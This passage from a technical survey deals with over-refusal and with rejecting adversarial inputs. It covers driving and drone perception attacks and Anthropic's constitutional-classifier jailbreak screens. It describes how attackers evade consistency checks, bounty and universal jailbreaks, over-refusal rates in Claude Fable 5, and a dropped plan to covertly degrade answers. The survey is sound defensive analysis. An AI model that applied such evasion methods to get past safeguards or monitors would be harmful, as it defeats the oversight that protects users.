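To get a ghost car past the check, an attacker would have to fool both the camera detector and the outlining network, and also produce a car-shaped cluster of lidar points on the road. That seems hard, but nobody tried it here, since the artificial data contained only displaced boxes, not optimised attacks. Because the system rejects any box without a matching outline, an attacker could also try to hide a real car from the outlining network, which would make the safety check delete a correct detection.

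### Comparing outlines across tasks

The edge of a car should appear in the same place in the camera image, a map of distances and a map that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a single network to produce both maps from one image. They extracted edges from the image and the two maps, then measured how similar the edges were in each of the three pairs. A pair counts as suspicious if its similarity falls below a threshold set on clean images for a false positive rate of 5%. The system rejects the image if at least two pairs are suspicious.

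The attacker must now keep three sets of edges aligned while making the maps wrong. Klingner and colleagues tested this with projected gradient descent, adding a term that rewarded matching edges. On images from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the system caught 38% of these attacks with changes of 2 brightness levels, 83% with changes of 4 and 99% with changes of 8. On KITTI, another driving dataset, it caught 8%, 28% and 77% for the same sizes of change. They suggest more robust training against the small changes that the test misses.

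Klingner and colleagues concluded that even an attacker with full knowledge could not easily evade the test. But the term for matching edges hardly changed the detection rates, which suggests that it had little effect on the search. The attack was also designed to make both maps as wrong as possible everywhere, which scrambles the edges. They did not try erasing one pedestrian from both maps while leaving the rest of the street alone, which would disturb the overall similarity much less.

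*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the boxes from an object detector with the outlines from a segmentation network. The comparison is meant to detect an attack no matter which part of the image the attacker changes.

### What the car should do after a rejection

A photo-sorting program can leave a rejected image unlabelled, but a moving car still has to steer and brake, and ignoring a rejected object could be the worst choice. If an attack causes another car to be classified as a person, the label is false but there is still something solid in the road. Man and colleagues therefore recommend warning the planning software rather than instructing it to ignore the object. The planner could then keep the object's position and treat its class as unknown.

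Replacing the label, as PhySense can, is more useful when the new label is right, but dangerous when a false alarm causes a real pedestrian to be relabelled as a vehicle. PercepGuard often made this kind of mistake in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Vivekanandan and colleagues go further and delete rejected boxes, because braking for an object that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. In their experiments, lidar noise and motion sometimes led the system to reject real cars.

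False alarms are also more frequent than a rate of 5% suggests, because the rate applies to each object. With 20 objects in view, the system would wrongly flag one on average. A planner that braked for every warning would brake so often that it could hardly drive in a city.

Allowing fewer false alarms usually means missing more attacks. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) measured this trade-off for lane markings in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*. Their system cuts out a strip of the image along each detected lane line, straightens it, and uses a small network to judge whether the line is real. Under an adaptive attack that changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the system missed 8.2% of fake lanes when it rejected 5% of real ones, and 49.6% when it rejected only 1%.

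The check also has to finish before the car must act. PhySense took 0.037 seconds on average, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels half a metre. In a simulator, this delay moved the car's path by less than 3 centimetres in each direction. The energy test took 0.68 seconds per object on an ordinary processor, in which a car at the same speed travels 9 metres. Vivekanandan and colleagues expected a graphics processor to shorten this time considerably.

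### Tests in which the car keeps driving

Most of these experiments used recorded video, so a wrong label could not affect later frames. In a closed-loop test, the software drives, and its mistakes change its later inputs. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, ran such tests in CARLA on Transfuser and Interfuser, two systems that turn sensor readings directly into driving decisions. They attacked only the cameras.

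One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by shaking a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips like those electromagnetic interference can cause, and a third added faint patterns that object detectors mistake for objects. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for each collision with another vehicle.

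| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Severe coloured strips, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe coloured strips, every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |
| False objects (8 levels), every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| False objects (8 levels), every 11th frame | 60 | 42 |

The simulation ran at 20 frames per second, so attacking every 11th frame disturbed the input about twice a second. For Transfuser, blur at this rate caused the equivalent of two collisions with other vehicles. Such intermittent attacks are a problem for PercepGuard, which needs several frames of a track before it can check an object.

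Interfuser, which has a safety controller that restricts its actions, usually did better under attack. But the controller caused so many unnecessary stops that, even without an attack, the car ran out of time after 74% of the route. The individual scores are noisy. They come from a single 1,130-metre route, and Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares three overlapping camera views and two successive frames. It identified all 4,450 test samples correctly, in 0.16 milliseconds each. But it had trained on the same three attacks, and none was designed to evade it. A method that learned only from clean images could distinguish blur from normal driving, but not the other two attacks. The detector did not control the car in these tests, so they do not show whether detection would have prevented collisions. Sahu and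 colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop or hand control to a simpler backup system, but they left this to future work. If the alarm triggered a stop, an attacker could set it off deliberately to stop the car.

### Wrong answers that obey the laws of motion

A consistency check can fail even when it works as designed, if the attacker's false scene is physically possible. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on drones that follow a person. The drone estimates its distance from the size of the box its tracker draws around the person, and flies forward when the box shrinks. A pattern printed on an umbrella makes the tracker draw too small a box, as if the person were walking away, so the drone flies closer. The pattern keeps working as the drone approaches.

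The attack pulled the researchers' own test drone dangerously close in every trial. They also used it to capture or crash commercial drones without access to the drones' software. They designed the false boxes to change smoothly to get past existing consistency checks. PercepGuard checks whether an object's label conflicts with its movement, but here the label is correct and the box moves as it would for a real person walking away. A separate distance measurement could reveal the error, because the distance to the person is shrinking while the box makes it appear to grow.

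*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a similar attack on self-driving cars. A fixed camouflage pattern makes an object's estimated position drift as the viewing angle changes. The drift is smooth enough to pass through the tracking software, and in simulation it caused the car to brake unnecessarily or abandon an overtaking manoeuvre. The possible defences listed in the paper include checking physical consistency and combining several sensors. Combining sensors seems more promising here, since the false path already looks physically consistent and a lidar could measure the object's actual position.

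## Screening a chatbot's inputs and outputs

Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt, with no perturbation budget to limit the changes, and the attack succeeds as long as the reply contains what they wanted. There is no natural measure of distance between a harmless prompt and an attacked one, so Tramèr's theorem and the defences that assume a budget do not apply.

A screen for a chatbot tests for forbidden content instead of unfamiliar data. A request for help with a chemical weapon can be ordinary English that closely resembles the training data. The model's answer may be correct, but the operator wants to withhold it because it is dangerous. The screen fails if it lets a harmful answer through, and it makes a false rejection if it refuses a harmless request.

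Jailbreaks are attacks on a chatbot's safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two generations of a screen against them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first and focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

They used a simple model to explain why partial answers worry them less. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps to make, and each step has a 95% chance of working with complete instructions and a 50% chance with half the detail missing. Someone with complete instructions succeeds $0.95^{50}$ = 7.7% of the time. If the attacker gets complete instructions for only 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest, the average chance per step is 77%, and $0.77^{50}$ is about two in a million. Real steps are not independent, and people can retry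 a failed step, so the true benefit of the screen is probably much smaller.

### Training data from written rules

The first system has one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Both are language models that Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. The training data come from a "constitution", which lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes getting hold of restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and common medicines. Sharma and colleagues then built the training set as follows:

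1. A language model without safety training wrote questions on every topic in both lists, and answered them.
2. A second model removed the answers that were really refusals.
3. Further steps translated and paraphrased the examples, or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Contractors supplied extra harmless examples.

Like the early image detectors of Grosse and Gong, these classifiers learn from examples of attacks, but their designers can change the rules and generate new examples when they learn of a new threat. Adding examples from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can have a stricter threshold without refusing more of it.

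### Stopping a reply partway through

A chatbot shows its reply while it is still generating it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The output classifier can't wait for the end, so after each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $z_t$ is a number that the classifier computes from the first $t$ tokens. The system stops the reply as soon as $p_t$ exceeds the rejection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and successive values of $p_t$ would be 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20, the reply stops at the third token, even though the fourth value would have been below the threshold.

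The highest score so far therefore decides the outcome, and training takes this into account. It compares the label of the complete reply with

$$\hat p_t = (1-\omega)\,p_t + \omega \max_{s \le t} p_s,$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum alone can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights.

A reply might reveal something harmful before the system stops it. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 replies to jailbreaks, cutting each one off where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 of them (1.17%), the part the user would have seen was already harmful. The surrounding software can also make the classifier less effective. During one test, a programming error let participants see up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made one attack look like a universal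 jailbreak.

To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of values for the two classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false rejections:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations;
- at most 5% refusals on single questions from WildChat;
- at most 5 points more refusals on OR-Bench, a test of whether chatbots refuse too much.

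### Results of the first system

The main test used ten questions about chemical weapons and a large set of jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues built by combining known methods. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, puts the number of prompts at 10,000. An attack succeeded if the reply covered at least a quarter of the topics that a model without safeguards would cover, including at least two harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave such replies to 86% of the prompts with only its safety training, and to 4.4% with the classifiers added. The 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues had already discarded prompts that failed against a model without safety training.

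The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

Chemists are affected more than these averages suggest. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. In real conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% of requests, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attributed them to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical chemistry.

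The 4.4% comes from a fixed set of attacks. Some were designed to get past classifiers in general, but nobody adjusted them in response to this system's refusals. To test an earlier prototype against people who could adapt their attacks, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants knew the system's design but not its weights, and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got the prototype to answer all ten questions, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result is weak evidence about the robustness of a version that people could use.

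In February 2025, Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and asked the public to jailbreak it. No one succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that participants got feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have, and that the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

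### Scoring the reply together with the prompt

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past a system that examined prompts and replies separately, so they built the successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, then rescores the prompt and reply together as the reply grows. The joint test in deep Bayes also scored an input together with an output, but that output was only a class label.

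Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack this system and three others. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the results, with the older design's compute use set to 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
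|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. If it were no better than the older design, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. Pooling all three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a result at least that favourable about one time in 20. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the queries as independent, when one skilled participant can send thousands. An improvement is still plausible, since a classifier that sees both sides of a conversation has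 more information.

### A cheap test first, then a better one

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model had to process every reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by putting a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, and only the larger one can refuse.

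A false alarm at the first stage uses only some computing time, so that stage's threshold can be much stricter than users would otherwise tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set it to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. They set the second stage's threshold so that the larger classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone.

The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, which uses numbers that the chatbot has to compute anyway. If $\psi_t$ is the list of the chatbot's internal activations at token $t$, the probe computes

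$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe is harder to train than it looks, because each training label describes a whole exchange. A harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to give those sentences a high score as well. Cunningham and colleagues averaged $z_t$ over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weighted each position's loss by

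$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

If the averages at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which the designers want because one alarm is enough to interrupt a reply. The averaging prevents one odd token from triggering a flag.

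When the probe's score exceeds its threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score is 2, suggesting an attack, and the classifier's is −3, suggesting none, the total is −0.25, so a confident classifier score can override the probe's. Combining the two caught more attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the probe's and the classifier's scores than between the scores of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

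The final system ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment that scored conversations without affecting them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million requests would lead to 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Most of those refusals would probably be false alarms, because real attacks are likely to be rare.

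Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues remeasured the older design, it refused 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is only about a third. The two-stage system without a probe refused even less, at 0.036%. The clearest improvement is in computing, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

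Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This result is only modestly reassuring. The bounty participants had also found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with much effort and automated tools.

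### Refusals in everyday use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for several fields, including biology and cybersecurity. A flagged request normally goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user still gets an answer. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company estimated this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that researchers complained within hours. An immunologist reported that ordinary cancer terminology set off the safeguards.

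Outside testers also found high rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the weaker model took over on about 8% of the tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates are far above 0.05%, but they come from a different model with wider restrictions, and test questions are much more technical than normal traffic. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist describes being switched to the weaker model for asking "What is protein?"

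Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false positives in biology and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. A version of Chow's rule shows how far this reasoning can go. Suppose a request is harmful with probability $p$, a harmful answer costs $H$, and refusing a harmless request costs $r$. The system should refuse when

$$pH > (1-p)\,r, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{r}{r+H}.$$

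If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as a false rejection, the system should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Offering a weaker model's answer instead of refusing makes $r$ smaller, which lowers the threshold further. At such a low threshold, the system's performance depends almost entirely on how accurately it scores harmless requests, because a small error is enough to block a harmless question about protein.

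In August 2026, Anthropic reduced these blocks on harmless biology questions by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* attributes the reduction to rewritten rules and new training data, with advice from experts. The system still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, including those from people developing medicines.

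Rejection can also lower the model's test scores. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 and its successor scored zero on tasks where safeguards intervened. On most other tests, a weaker model finished the blocked tasks, which probably lowered the scores too.

Users can at least see these rejections. Anthropic originally planned to give worse answers, without saying so, to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Critics objected that they could no longer trust or fairly test the model, and within days the company began openly passing these requests to a weaker model instead. Hiding a rejection defeats much of the purpose of a reject option, because the user doesn't know to look for the answer elsewhere.

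Anthropic has also made probing the safeguards more expensive. According to its help pages, it charges for some requests that the classifiers block before any reply, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. It does this only in biology and two other categories, the ones with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Despite strict screening, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards by 12 June, three days after the model's release, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5*.

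### Asking the model how sure it is

A simpler approach would be to ask the chatbot for its confidence in each answer and reject those with confidence below, say, 80%. This works even if the provider keeps the model's internal probabilities secret. It might catch wrong answers, but it could not replace a screen for forbidden content, because a model may be rightly confident in a dangerous answer.

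Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much adversarial attacks change the confidence that language models state in their answers. They asked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 questions about medicine, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning, and ran smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. Their attacks made small changes to the wording and kept the changes that lowered the stated confidence.

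One attack replaced, swapped or removed words. It lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions by an average of 17.6 points, or 7.6 points over all questions. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been right. Another attack added an optimised string of words to the instructions the model receives before any question. This lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by up to 29.5 points. An attacker could use either method to force rejections, much as *JevBreak* did to flood human reviewers.

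Attacks that change a chatbot's answer without lowering its confidence are a bigger problem for a rejection threshold. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about common misconceptions, the word-swapping attack lowered its confidence on only 9% of them, and its average confidence fell from 94.1% to 93.4%. The attack changed 21.6% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so most of the changed answers must have come with no loss of confidence. Obadinma and Zhu also tried a standard set of adversarial sentences that other researchers had designed to cause errors, without regard to confidence. These reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by 5% at most.

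A chatbot's stated confidence seems to depend little on the question. Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important, and average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. The answers changed much more consistently.

Asking for a separate confidence at each step of the reasoning produced lower figures, but attacks could also lower them more easily. On medical questions, Llama-3-8B's average confidence fell from 58% to 44% under the word-swapping attack.

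The usual defences did not help much. Two of them alter the prompt before the model answers: one paraphrases it and the other changes it at random. Both removed little of the attack's effect, and both altered the model's stated confidence on many unattacked questions. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts missed most of the attacked ones.

Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence, which an attacker would want in order to get a wrong answer accepted. They expected such attacks to have less room to work because stated confidence is already high. But a wrong answer given with 93% confidence passes an 80% threshold without such an attack. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and stated confidence may be more reliable in newer ones. An operator would still need to test the threshold on questions reworded to change the answer while keeping the confidence high.
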